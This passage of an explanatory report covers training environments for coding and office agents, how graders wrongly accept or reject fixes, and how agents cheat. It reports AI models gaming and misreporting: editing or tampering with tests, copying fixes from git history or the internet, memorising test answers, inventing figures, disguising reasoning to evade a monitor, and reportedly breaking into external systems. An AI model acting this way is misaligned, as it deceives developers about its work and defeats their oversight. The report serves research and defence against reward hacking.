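*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes an environment builder called AutoBuilder, which reads the detailed test output instead of relying on a single success code. It accepts an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests are found and repeated runs give the same results. This would catch an environment where the new test works but most of the older ones never run, a failure that Qwen's check could miss.

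Templates and saved recipes from earlier builds raised AutoBuilder's success rate from 16.5% to 57.2%. AutoBuilder has produced more than 100,000 environments in 12 languages. Because the two teams used different repositories and conditions, its success rate is not directly comparable to Qwen's 75.9%.

Kuaishou also replaces the original issue text. It generates a problem statement mainly from the fix, a list of required behaviour mainly from the tests, and a list of names and data structures that the solution must use. The model therefore sees the grading requirements before it starts. This makes the task fairer, but less like ordinary programming, where bug reports are often vague and the programmer has to find out what the user wants.

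### Correct fixes that fail and wrong fixes that pass

The before-and-after check shows that the broken code fails and that one particular fix passes, but not how the grader will treat other fixes. The grader can reject a correct fix, which is a false negative. For example, if the programmer who repaired the calendar put the new rule in a function called "is_leap" and the new test calls that function, a model that corrects the rule without creating "is_leap" will fail. The grader can also accept a wrong fix, which is a false positive. A patch that treats no year divisible by 100 as a leap year would pass all three tests in the table but break February 2000, which the library used to get right.

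OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a false negative much like the first example. In a task based on pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import the function "get_annotation", which the issue doesn't mention. Many valid solutions therefore crash before the tests can check their behavior. Three experts had screened each of the benchmark's 500 pull-request tasks for such faults. OpenAI later had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

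Some tasks fail because the instruction is unclear. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a later report from the Qwen team, gives an example from a project called Neet, where the issue refers readers to comments in a private Slack channel. The tests reasonably require the program to handle certain large integers correctly, but nobody could learn this from the instruction.

In other tasks the instruction is clear, but the tests check something else. One task uses an issue from PlasmaPy, a library for plasma physics, that describes an import failing when an optional package is missing, but the task's tests check physics calculations. Another task's test requires a message to contain the original programmer's spelling mistake, so a model that spells the word correctly fails.

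When a task's description and tests don't match, either could be at fault. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests cover three that the same pull request fixed. OpenAI at first described the tests in such cases as too wide. By the time of *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro, it had renamed the category "underspecified prompts". The audit estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken, partly because programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to define what every correct solution must do. The same problem applies to training tasks built from pull requests.

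### Qwen's judge of task quality

The Qwen team uses an AI agent as a judge to find faulty tasks. The judge receives each task's instruction, container and tests, and can read files and run commands. It rates how clear the instruction is and decides whether the tests match it, require more than it specifies, or pass incomplete work.

The team compared the judge's verdicts with human annotators' verdicts. Precision is the share of tasks the judge approved that the annotators also approved. Recall is the share of tasks the annotators approved that the judge also approved.

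| Version of the judge | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With examples and the reference fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

When the judge has examples, it approves only instructions that people also found clear. It is less reliable on whether the tests match, because it has to work out from the source code what the tests check. Even when it has the reference fix, about a quarter of the tasks it approves on this point have tests that don't match. The differences between versions are also uncertain, because the recall figures are consistent with a test set of only 47 well-matched tasks, in which a single verdict changes recall by about two percentage points.

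Filtering with this judge therefore reduces the share of faulty tasks, but many remain. Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that draws on Qwen's and uses a similar judge to check whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour.

### Why never-solved tasks are often defective

The Qwen team found that low-quality tasks were much more common among the tasks one of its models never solved than among those it solved often. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured the same pattern in SWE-Gym. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, checked each condition in the fail-to-pass tests. If either flagged a condition as possibly rejecting correct work, agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. The researchers recorded a false negative only if the tests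 rejected that fix.

They also had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt each task eight times. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of the tasks the model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

Language models decided which alternative fixes were reasonable, so these percentages are not exact. But labels from human annotators in an earlier project show a similar gap, 61% versus 21%. Zhang and colleagues found further evidence by adding the missing requirement to each task's instructions. Successes in eight attempts rose by an average of 2.1 on the repaired tasks and did not change on unrepaired tasks that they retested. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

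Some tasks that a model never solves are sound but difficult. When Kuaishou's team gave its model hints about what to inspect or verify, without revealing the solution, the pass rate on tasks it had never solved rose to roughly 20%. The team had already rewritten its instructions and removed unclear tasks, so its unsolved tasks were probably less often defective than those in SWE-Gym.

### How filtering changes training

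The Qwen team trained one model only on tasks that its judge approved and another on unfiltered tasks. The first did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and the two did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

In a more controlled comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained their small model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited ones of similar difficulty, and ran each version three times. The model scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro when trained on the audited tasks. Replacing the never-solved tasks with ones the model sometimes solved brought no such gain.

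A task that the model always fails leaves the weights unchanged, so removing it does little beyond saving computing. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves are more harmful. An attempt may succeed because it happened to match a detail missing from the instruction, such as a function name, and training then strengthens that lucky guess. These faulty tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups with mixed rewards in the run on original tasks.

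Wrong fixes that pass are common too. On the audited tasks, about 26% of the different passing fixes were wrong, and the researchers could not tell whether another 37% were correct. One fix for the data library pandas passed every test but ignored a setting that the user could choose. Some of the 26% may be correct, because when two of the researchers checked 15 of the supposedly wrong fixes by hand, one agreed with the verdict on 10 and the other on 12.

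The researchers then wrote new tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes. Training with these tests made no detectable difference to the model's later scores. This is only weak evidence that false positives do little harm at this rate, because most of the wrong fixes still earned a reward. The benchmarks also grade fixes with tests from pull requests, so a model that had learned to take more care over untested behaviour might not score any higher.

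### Design quality and maintainability

Even a flawless test suite would pass a clumsy fix to the calendar, such as a long list of years in which February has 28 days. The next programmer would have to extend the list and might never find the underlying rule. Tests also give a model no reason to reuse the repository's existing functions, follow the project's naming style or keep the change small.

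Kuaishou's team scores the whole trajectory as well as the result. Simple rules first remove attempts that are invalid or exploit the tests. A separate score then reflects factors such as how well the model explored the code, whether it followed the repository's conventions, how small its patch was and how thoroughly it checked its work. Successes that relied on a shortcut count for less or are removed from the training data.

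For larger jobs, in which a model writes a whole program from a description, the Qwen team uses an agent as the grader. The agent turns the description into a checklist, tests the program against it and scores the program's overall quality. At first it often read the code without running anything, and it sometimes repaired the program before grading it. After the team revised its prompt, the agent picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, as judged by the original project's tests. The agent can therefore partly replace those tests, but it remains unclear whether it can recognise code that will be easy to maintain.

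A benchmark can also make poor code design show up in later test results. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 tasks, each a series of 5 to 15 jobs, and the model starts each new job from the code it left after the previous one. In one task, the model writes a program that runs version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it in stages to version 5.5. Lua's official specifications define what the model must build, and the official test suites check it, which helps keep the instructions and the grader aligned.

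A bad design decision in the first job can make all the later ones harder. The strongest of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every job in only 18.5% of its attempts. Another cause of failure was that models often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations. Training on tasks like these would also be expensive, because each job has a time limit of two to four hours. When a late job fails, the reward doesn't show which earlier decision was responsible.

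## When coding agents cheat their tests

Some wrong fixes pass because nobody wrote a test for the part that is wrong. Others pass because the model aimed for a passing result instead of fixing the bug, for example by editing the tests or copying the original programmer's fix. *The Verification Horizon* treats this form of reward hacking as a special kind of false positive. It is probably more harmful in training than an accidental false positive, because a way of finding the original fix may work in thousands of repositories, while a gap in the calendar library's tests helps with only one task.

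### How training strengthens a shortcut

A test suite only approximates what the designer wants, and training reinforces whatever passes the tests. A model can learn to cheat without intending to, because an attempt that finds a shortcut by chance earns the same reward as a real fix.

Suppose 5% of attempts at a hard task use a shortcut that always passes, and the other 95% are honest and pass 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 pass by using the shortcut, and 95 of the 950 honest ones pass. Cheating accounts for 50 of the 145 rewarded attempts, or about a third.

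On this task, GRPO strengthens the honest attempts that pass, but on balance it pushes the model away from honest work. With a mean reward of 0.145 and a standard deviation of 0.352, each passing attempt has an advantage of about +2.43 and each failing one about −0.41. Cheats always pass, so they average +2.43, while honest attempts average −0.13 because nine in ten fail. If the shortcut's share of attempts grows to 20%, the pass rate rises from 14.5% to 28%, which looks like progress, but the share of attempts that really fix the bug falls from 9.5% to 8%.

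Cheats make up a smaller share of the rewarded attempts when a task is easy. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time and 5% of all attempts still pass by cheating, that share is only about 6%.

### Four design faults

Most of the shortcuts that developers describe come from a few mistakes in building the environment. One is leaving the answer inside it. Builders usually copy a whole repository and restore it to the version just before the fix. But Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that Git, the program that records a repository's history, keeps the later versions, including the fix, in its storage until a clean-up removes them. Builders therefore need to delete those versions permanently before the model starts.

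Another fault is letting the model change the tests that will grade it. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) deliberately built this weakness into *EvilGenie*, an environment where agents could edit the test files or write code that simply returned the expected answers. They compared three ways of detecting cheating: extra tests that the agent never saw, an AI judge, and a check for edited test files. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little. A designer can keep edits from affecting the grade by using a separate copy of the tests that the model can't reach.

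A model that can read the scoring code may try to score well without doing the task. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of small tasks. One task was to summarise an article, but the article's file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary. Visible tests carry a similar risk. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), an agent asked to write a compiler instead wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorised results. Hiding every test would prevent this, but programmers normally run tests as they work, so a common compromise is to show some tests and hide others.

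The last fault is that agents can find the answer online. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, ran the benchmark SWE-bench Verified with internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed. Some agents used the connection to read newer versions of the libraries they were asked to fix, which already contained the fixes.

Copying fixes can greatly inflate scores. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an agent audit attempts at SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of its successful attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the repositories' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's score would have fallen to about 32% if it had been unable to solve any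 of the tasks it cheated on, so it evidently could solve most of them without copying.

### What Qwen found in its own model

Besides deleting later history, the Qwen team had switched off the network for tasks that didn't need it. It then used an automated reviewer to check its Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at the training tasks for behaviour that could lead to a pass without proper debugging. Of all attempts, 60.0% passed.

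| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from 60.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | −8.4 points |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | −3.4 points |
| Shaping the patch around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% | −3.6 points |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% | −18.5 points |
| Looking up a fix from outside | 7.0% | 61.7% | +1.7 points |
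| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | +12.4 points |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% | −12.7 points |

Only two of the seven behaviours were associated with a higher pass rate, and both involve searching for the answer. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that closing the known leaks had removed much of the other five's advantage. That may be right, but the table can't establish it. A model is more likely to try tricks when it is stuck, so attempts with tricks probably come disproportionately from hard tasks. A trick could raise the pass rate on those tasks and still leave it below the overall average.

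The team's remedy was a monitor that checks each training attempt's commands, opened and edited files, network connections and final patch against a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original pull request. When an attempt matches, the training program penalizes the tokens involved. Periodically, an AI reviewer examines a new sample of attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or set off the monitor, and the team adds any recurring new trick to the list.

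To measure the effect, the team counted a pass as "hacked" if the attempt also set off the monitor and "clean" if it did not. The figures below are averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and the last row is the sum of hacked and clean passes.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Set off the monitor, whether or not they passed | 37.76% | 1.31% |
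| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The pass rate of the model that cheated was nearly eight percentage points higher, so a developer looking only at the test results would have chosen the wrong model. The gap was widest on SWE-bench Verified, where the unmonitored model had more hacked passes (41.35%) than clean ones (36.49%). Its clean pass rate fell sharply late in training while its overall pass rate stayed high, much as in the worked example above.

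The report credits this improvement to both the monitor and the team's filter for faulty tasks, but it compares training with and without the monitor, which provides little evidence about the filter. The team also used the same monitor to penalise the model in training and to label passes as hacked or clean, so a pass that used a trick missing from the monitor's list would count as clean. A hacked pass also counts as a failure even if the model could have solved the task honestly, as Cursor's results suggest it often could. Part of the 20-point rise in clean passes may therefore come from the model using skills it already had.

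### Blocking, discarding and penalising

Other developers rely more on preventing access to the answer. The Microsoft-led team behind *Agent Lightning v1.0* saw a small Qwen model, during training, fetch the original source code from the repository's history or download it from the internet in several ways. The team disabled Git commands, hid the history and blocked all network traffic except to approved services. This takes little effort and is hard to get around. But programmers often consult a repository's history to learn why the code is written as it is, and a model trained this way gets no practice at that.

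*IQuest-Q1* (2026), IQuest Research's report on a coding model with downloadable weights, describes a more selective approach. Before an attempt, the team cleans the repository but usually keeps its history up to the starting point. During the attempt, the harness checks the model's commands and blocks those that would fetch an existing solution. It notifies the model of each block so that the model can carry on honestly. Afterwards, the team uses fixed rules and AI judges to search the record for cheating that the blocks missed. The team drops confirmed cheats from the training data and uses them to write new blocking rules. For one benchmark, in which the model rebuilds a program from its behaviour, the container holds only the compiled program and its documentation, so there is no source code to find.

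If the training program discards an attempt that cheats, the shortcut gets no reward, but nothing makes it less likely next time. A penalty does make it less likely, and IQuest's design includes one during reinforcement learning as well. But the model may learn to avoid detection instead. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes research in which developers penalised models for writing about cheating in their reasoning. The models could learn to disguise the reasoning and keep cheating. Qwen's monitor is less vulnerable to this because it checks actions, and a model can't copy a fix without opening it.

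Only one of these three reports, Qwen's, measures how much its defences reduced cheating, so it is hard to say whether the simpler blocks would have worked as well.

### Searching for answers that aren't there

Coding models may keep looking for a shortcut even after it has been blocked. Gui tested nine models on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and ran each model three times per task. The models had no network access and the repositories' later history had been removed, so there was no fix to find. Nearly every model still looked for one at some point. Typically, a model first tried to solve the task honestly, got stuck, and then searched the repository's history for the later fix. It might then search Git's internal storage and finally the rest of the machine. These searches were rare on the easier tasks.

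Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't compare models trained with and without such leaks. The counts may also be somewhat high, because the most serious category includes listing the installed libraries, which a programmer might do for ordinary reasons. Limiting the models to reading files may have raised the counts too, since it left them fewer honest ways to make progress once they were stuck.

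Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives more direct evidence. Nishimura-Gasparian and two colleagues studied four pairs of models, each consisting of a model and a version of it given reasoning training. In every pair, the reasoning-trained version exploited flaws in its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere, which fits the idea that models pick up the habit largely from coding tasks. But the earlier models sometimes lacked the skill to carry out an exploit, so part of the rise reflects greater ability. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also found the highest rate of exploits among 13 models, 13.9%, in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek rewarded almost entirely for correct results.

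But reinforcement learning doesn't always teach models to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. The researchers had more trouble than they expected getting models to cheat in it. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a trick from one problem to another. When they trained models to imitate cheating, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models extended it to other problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did.

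Models can also act outside the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

### How often models cheat

Rates of cheating depend heavily on the test. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of software tasks and 30.4% on another, where it could see the scoring function. Asking the model not to cheat had little effect. In METR results that Rogero reproduces, the rate on one task was 80% with the original instructions, stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, and rose to 95% when the instructions asked for methods the designer had likely intended. None of the wordings tested brought it below 70%. More specific instructions seem to help more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues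 found that telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the environment substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it.

The most recent comparison comes from the AI security company Gray Swan (2026), which launched a public tracker of model behaviour on December 1. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's announcement gives only a range for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, 0.7% to 9.5%, and its lower end doesn't match the 0.8% in the press. The company funds these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. It also does private evaluations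 for AI labs and developed other benchmarks in the tracker with NVIDIA, although iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists NVIDIA's models among the worst for cheating.

Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have many chances a day to act dishonestly. In 100 situations like the test scenarios, an agent would act dishonestly about once at a rate of 0.8%, about four times at 4.1% and about 63 times at 62.8%.

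It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero's review found that stronger models cheated more in Cursor's data, except among GPT models, and on a benchmark called ImpossibleBench, except among Claude models. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. But Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models did less of what they call reward hacking.

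Their result depends on an unusual definition. SpecBench has 30 programming jobs, from a small program of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each job, the agent can see tests that check one feature at a time. Hidden tests then combine those features, without adding any requirement that the specification doesn't contain. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping results separately, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The measure is

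gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An agent that passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 points. All the models came close to passing every visible test, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Larger programs also had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points among jobs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000, where a program passed all its visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

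This measure includes both the memorising compiler and programs written in good faith whose parts don't work together, so a weak model can have a large gap simply because it is bad at designing big programs. But Cursor counts copied fixes, which can take skill to find. The findings are compatible because, as models improve, they leave fewer parts of a program broken by accident and get better at finding answers they weren't meant to see.

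A model's developer seems to matter at least as much as its ability. In tests of 2025 models by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Grok 4 had the highest rate of cheating and Claude models had the lowest. Grok 4.7 and newer Claude models were again far apart in Gray Swan's tests. But a low average rate doesn't guarantee a low rate on a particular task. Thaman never saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheat, while METR found that a later Claude model, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark.

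### Patching flaws or replacing graders

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat the flaws that let agents cheat much as engineers treat security holes. They identified eight recurring kinds of flaw from past incidents and wrote a checklist for benchmark designers. They also built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to look for ways to game a benchmark so that its designers can fix the flaws before anyone relies on the scores.

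*The Verification Horizon* argues that reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched", because any grader captures only part of what people want and a model under continued training will find the part it leaves out. On this view, a grader that works today will stop working as the model improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding it. The report also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is correct. This rules out a perfect universal grader, but a training grader only has to judge the programs that one model writes, so the theorem is a poor guide to how good a grader can become in practice.

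Wang and colleagues' argument is convincing when the flaw is a leaked answer. As long as the isolation holds, no model, however capable, can copy a fix that is neither on the machine nor reachable from it. Qwen's argument is the stronger one when the flaw is in what the tests measure. A new hidden test can expose a table of memorised answers, but any finite set of tests leaves some behaviour unchecked, and larger programs have more unchecked behaviour.

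Both approaches use AI agents to search for exploits and then close them. They differ mainly in timing. An audit before training can catch only the exploits that current agents can find, whereas Qwen keeps examining new attempts as its model changes. Qwen's approach takes more work and depends on a reviewer that is itself a language model and can be fooled.

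## Copies of office software and invented companies

Unlike many code repositories, most office work doesn't come with tests. When an employee files an expense report, this mainly adds a record to a database. Developers turn such work into training tasks by copying the application, filling the copy with invented data and having a program inspect the data after each attempt.

### Why models practise on copies

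A model training in live software could pay a real bill or email a real customer by mistake, and nobody can restore the system exactly as it was for the next attempt. Li and colleagues also mention concerns about cost and data privacy. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) explains that real desktop programs rarely provide a reliable signal that a task is complete, so the developer often can't tell whether the model finished it.

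A copy lets the developer control the database as well as the screen, and start a fresh container for each attempt. Barber and Denain give copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal as examples. Turing has demonstrated DashDoor, modelled on a delivery app, and DeskZen, a helpdesk.

*Agent-Diff* (2026) reproduces the programming interfaces through which other software sends commands to products such as Slack and Google Calendar, but not the screens that people use.

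### One task in full: a customer record and an expense report

Suppose an employee named Priya asks the model to correct the last two digits of Northgate Dental's phone number from 24 to 42, and to file an expense report for her $86 lunch with the client. The starting database contains two customers with similar names, an inbox with the restaurant's receipt, and no expense reports. The model can search and edit customer records, read Priya's email, and create and submit expense reports with attachments. It can't approve reports or open other people's email.

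The model writes a short script that files the report and then updates the phone number. The first part works, but the second stops with an error because the model misspelt the name of the phone field. It corrects the spelling and runs the whole script again.

| Record | Start | Correct end | This attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate Dental, phone | 555-0124 | 555-0142 | 555-0142 |
| Northgate Dental Supply, phone | 555-0196 | 555-0196 | 555-0196 |
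| Priya's submitted reports | None | One for $86, with receipt | Two for $86, with receipts |

A careless check tests only whether Northgate Dental has the right number and whether a report for $86 was submitted with a receipt. Both are true, so the attempt earns the full reward, even though the company may now pay Priya $172. Training would then strengthen the habit of rerunning a script without checking what it has already done. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), which studies this kind of harm, points out that an ordinary error in the model's own code is enough to cause it.

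A careful check compares the whole database before and after the attempt. *Agent-Diff* matches records by their identifiers, lists every record that was inserted, deleted or changed, and compares the list with the expected changes. Priya's task should produce one changed record and one new record. This attempt produced two new records, so it fails. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies a similar comparison to 507 business tasks. It rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated records, but accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the correct end state.

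Comparing everything can also reject correct work. Many applications record when someone last edited a customer's record, and that time differs between attempts. The designer therefore has to exclude some fields, and each exclusion can hide a mistake. If the check ignores outgoing email because its wording varies, it won't catch a model that also sends Priya's receipt to the client. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls such unauthorised extra actions "collateral damage". In one example, an agent moves a calendar event and notifies people who have nothing to do with it.

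These side effects may be uncommon in simple work. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 729 tasks in business software. Their checks confirmed only that the intended change was present, but they also audited every request that altered data and found few unintended changes. Most of the tasks needed only a handful of commands in one system, so there were fewer chances for error than in a long job.

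The final data doesn't always show whether an agent met every requirement. If company policy requires checking the date on a receipt before filing it, an attempt that skips the check can end with the same database as one that includes it. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) therefore scores the steps an agent takes and its compliance with policy as well as the outcome. Plato, a start-up that sells simulated jobs, also says it checks both the result and how the agent got there (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

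### Tools, web pages and screenshots

A model could do Priya's task in three ways, and the same database check could grade them all.

| Way of acting | How the model changes the phone number | What it practises | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tools | Sends a command with the customer's ID and the new number | Choosing records, ordering steps and applying rules | Someone has to provide a tool for every necessary action |
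| Using a web page's structure | Reads a text outline of the page and types into the field labelled "Phone" | Working through menus, forms and search filters | Long page outlines at every step |
| Reading screenshots | Finds the field in an image, clicks on it and types | Finding controls by sight and noticing what changed | Images at every step, and often a whole operating system for each attempt |

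Using screenshots, a model can operate almost any program that a person can, including business systems that it can't access any other way. Tools let the model bypass the interface and focus on the decisions.

Bechard and colleagues, who work for the business-software company ServiceNow, measured some of these differences in existing models, without training them. Their browser agents received both page outlines and screenshots. A third kind of agent used a terminal to write its own commands to the software's programming interface. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were:

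| Agent | Tasks completed | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tools | 32.9% | $0.51 |
| Browser | 72.2% | $3.29 |
| Terminal | 72.7% | $0.56 |

The cost difference matters more in training because a model attempts each task many times. At these prices, 16 attempts at a task would cost about $53 in the browser and $9 in the terminal.

The agents with ready-made tools did badly mainly because the tools didn't cover the work. One agent, asked to order an iPad, found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead. In training, a missing tool can make a task impossible. The agents did worst on ServiceNow's own platform, where they had 83 narrow tools, and best on the business program ERPNext, where they had seven general ones. Giving them a single general tool for sending any command closed most of the gap with agents that used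 a terminal.

Some tasks are still easier in a browser than in a terminal. ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, which takes two clicks in the browser. The terminal agent sent what looked like the right command and received a success message, but nothing changed because the feature depends on data stored in the browser. Of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, the terminal agent solved 55 that the browser agent couldn't, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent couldn't. A model that practises using only one of the two is therefore likely to fail some tasks it could otherwise do.

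### Training on invented desktop programs

In *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice on invented programs helps a model use real ones. They had AI agents write 182 desktop applications in 12 categories, including mail programs, spreadsheets and image editors. They then collected attempts at tasks in these applications, filtered them, and trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the ones they kept, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

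The researchers tested the model on 244 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real programs, none of which had appeared in its training. They gave it three tries at each task. The share it solved at least once rose from 41.4% to 57.0%, or from 101 tasks to 139. They also trained a second copy of the model on attempts made in the real programs. The table shows the three programs where the invented applications helped most, the two where they helped least, and the total for all eight:

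| Program | Before training | Trained on invented programs | Trained on the real programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (images) | 53.9% | 84.6% | 84.6% |
| Chrome (web browser) | 28.3% | 58.7% | 54.4% |
| VS Code (code editor) | 30.4% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 27.7% | 31.9% | 44.7% |
| Impress (slides) | 48.9% | 53.2% | 68.1% |
| All eight | 41.4% | 57.0% | 61.5% |

The model clearly learned something about using a screen that carried over to unfamiliar programs. But it solved only two more of the 47 spreadsheet tasks and two more of the 47 slide tasks, the most typical office work in the test. Practice with the real programs helped much more on these tasks, perhaps because the invented programs lacked many of the real ones' functions. Each of the eight test programs also had a counterpart among the 12 training categories, so the results don't show how the model would do with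 an unfamiliar kind of program, such as tax software.

There is less public evidence on reinforcement learning from screenshots. *OSGym* (2025) describes a system that runs many copies of an operating system in parallel, and reports using it for 200 steps of such training. This training was meant to show that the system worked, not to measure how much the model improved. The start-up Deeptune told Fortune (2026) that its environments had contributed to recent advances in computer use at leading labs, but it sells those environments.

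### Cirrus Sleep and other invented companies

Priya's task involves only a few records. In a real office, the information a worker needs may be scattered among thousands of files, some of them wrong or out of date. Suppliers imitate this by inventing whole companies.

CoreCraft is an online seller of computer parts invented by the data company Surge AI. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's more than 2,500 linked records, covering customers, orders, warranties and company policies. Surge deliberately included conflicting dates, incomplete records and searches that return only part of the answer without a warning. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to find all of November's orders for a product. Its search returned ten orders, the maximum, going back only to November 18, and the model treated them as the full list. In a smaller database with eight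 such orders, the same search would have given the right answer.

Surge used GRPO to train GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on 1,000 CoreCraft tasks, with 16 attempts per task. The model acted through 23 tools rather than a screen. Its pass rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks across 32 applications, its average pass rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

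An AI judge set the training reward by comparing the model's final response with a list of criteria, so the model could earn credit for falsely claiming to have processed a refund. Mehta and colleagues think the environment's realism helped the skills carry over, but they didn't train on a simpler version for comparison. Building realistic environments by hand may not be essential, since *AgentMercury* (2026) reports gains on unfamiliar email, calendar and personnel tasks after training in automatically written business environments.

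The Atlantic has described a more elaborate invented company, a pillow maker called Cirrus Sleep. According to a summary by the radio station WOWO, Turing created the company and gave its imaginary employees salaries, personal lives, performance reviews and workplace disputes. Another simulation, of a wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, has more than 100 invented documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate.

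*Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) is Turing's own account of Cirrus Sleep, a company with more than 1,100 files from its first financial year, including contracts, payroll, board papers and a year of Slack messages. The payroll matches the staff list and the accounts match the bank statements, but some other figures differ by design. For example, the accounts and the raw sales data might give different numbers of orders, each correct for its own purpose. Someone preparing a report has to work out which number to use, and can check other files to see who produced a figure or what the board approved.

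The extra files also make it easier to catch invented answers. One model, which had to reconcile a revenue adjustment that existed only as monthly totals, made up amounts for individual orders, with plausible order numbers. Another lacked monthly customer figures, so it invented a smooth series that added up to the correct annual total. Checking only the total would have missed this, but Turing's rubric also covered where the figures came from.

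Turing has published benchmark results for 40 Cirrus Sleep tasks, though it also intends the underlying platform to be used for training. The best of six models, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 41.3 out of 100. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between their scores mean little.

Office gossip may help a model work out why two departments disagree or whom to ask for a missing document. It also gives the model needed practice at ignoring messages that don't matter.

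### Which workplace habits a model might learn

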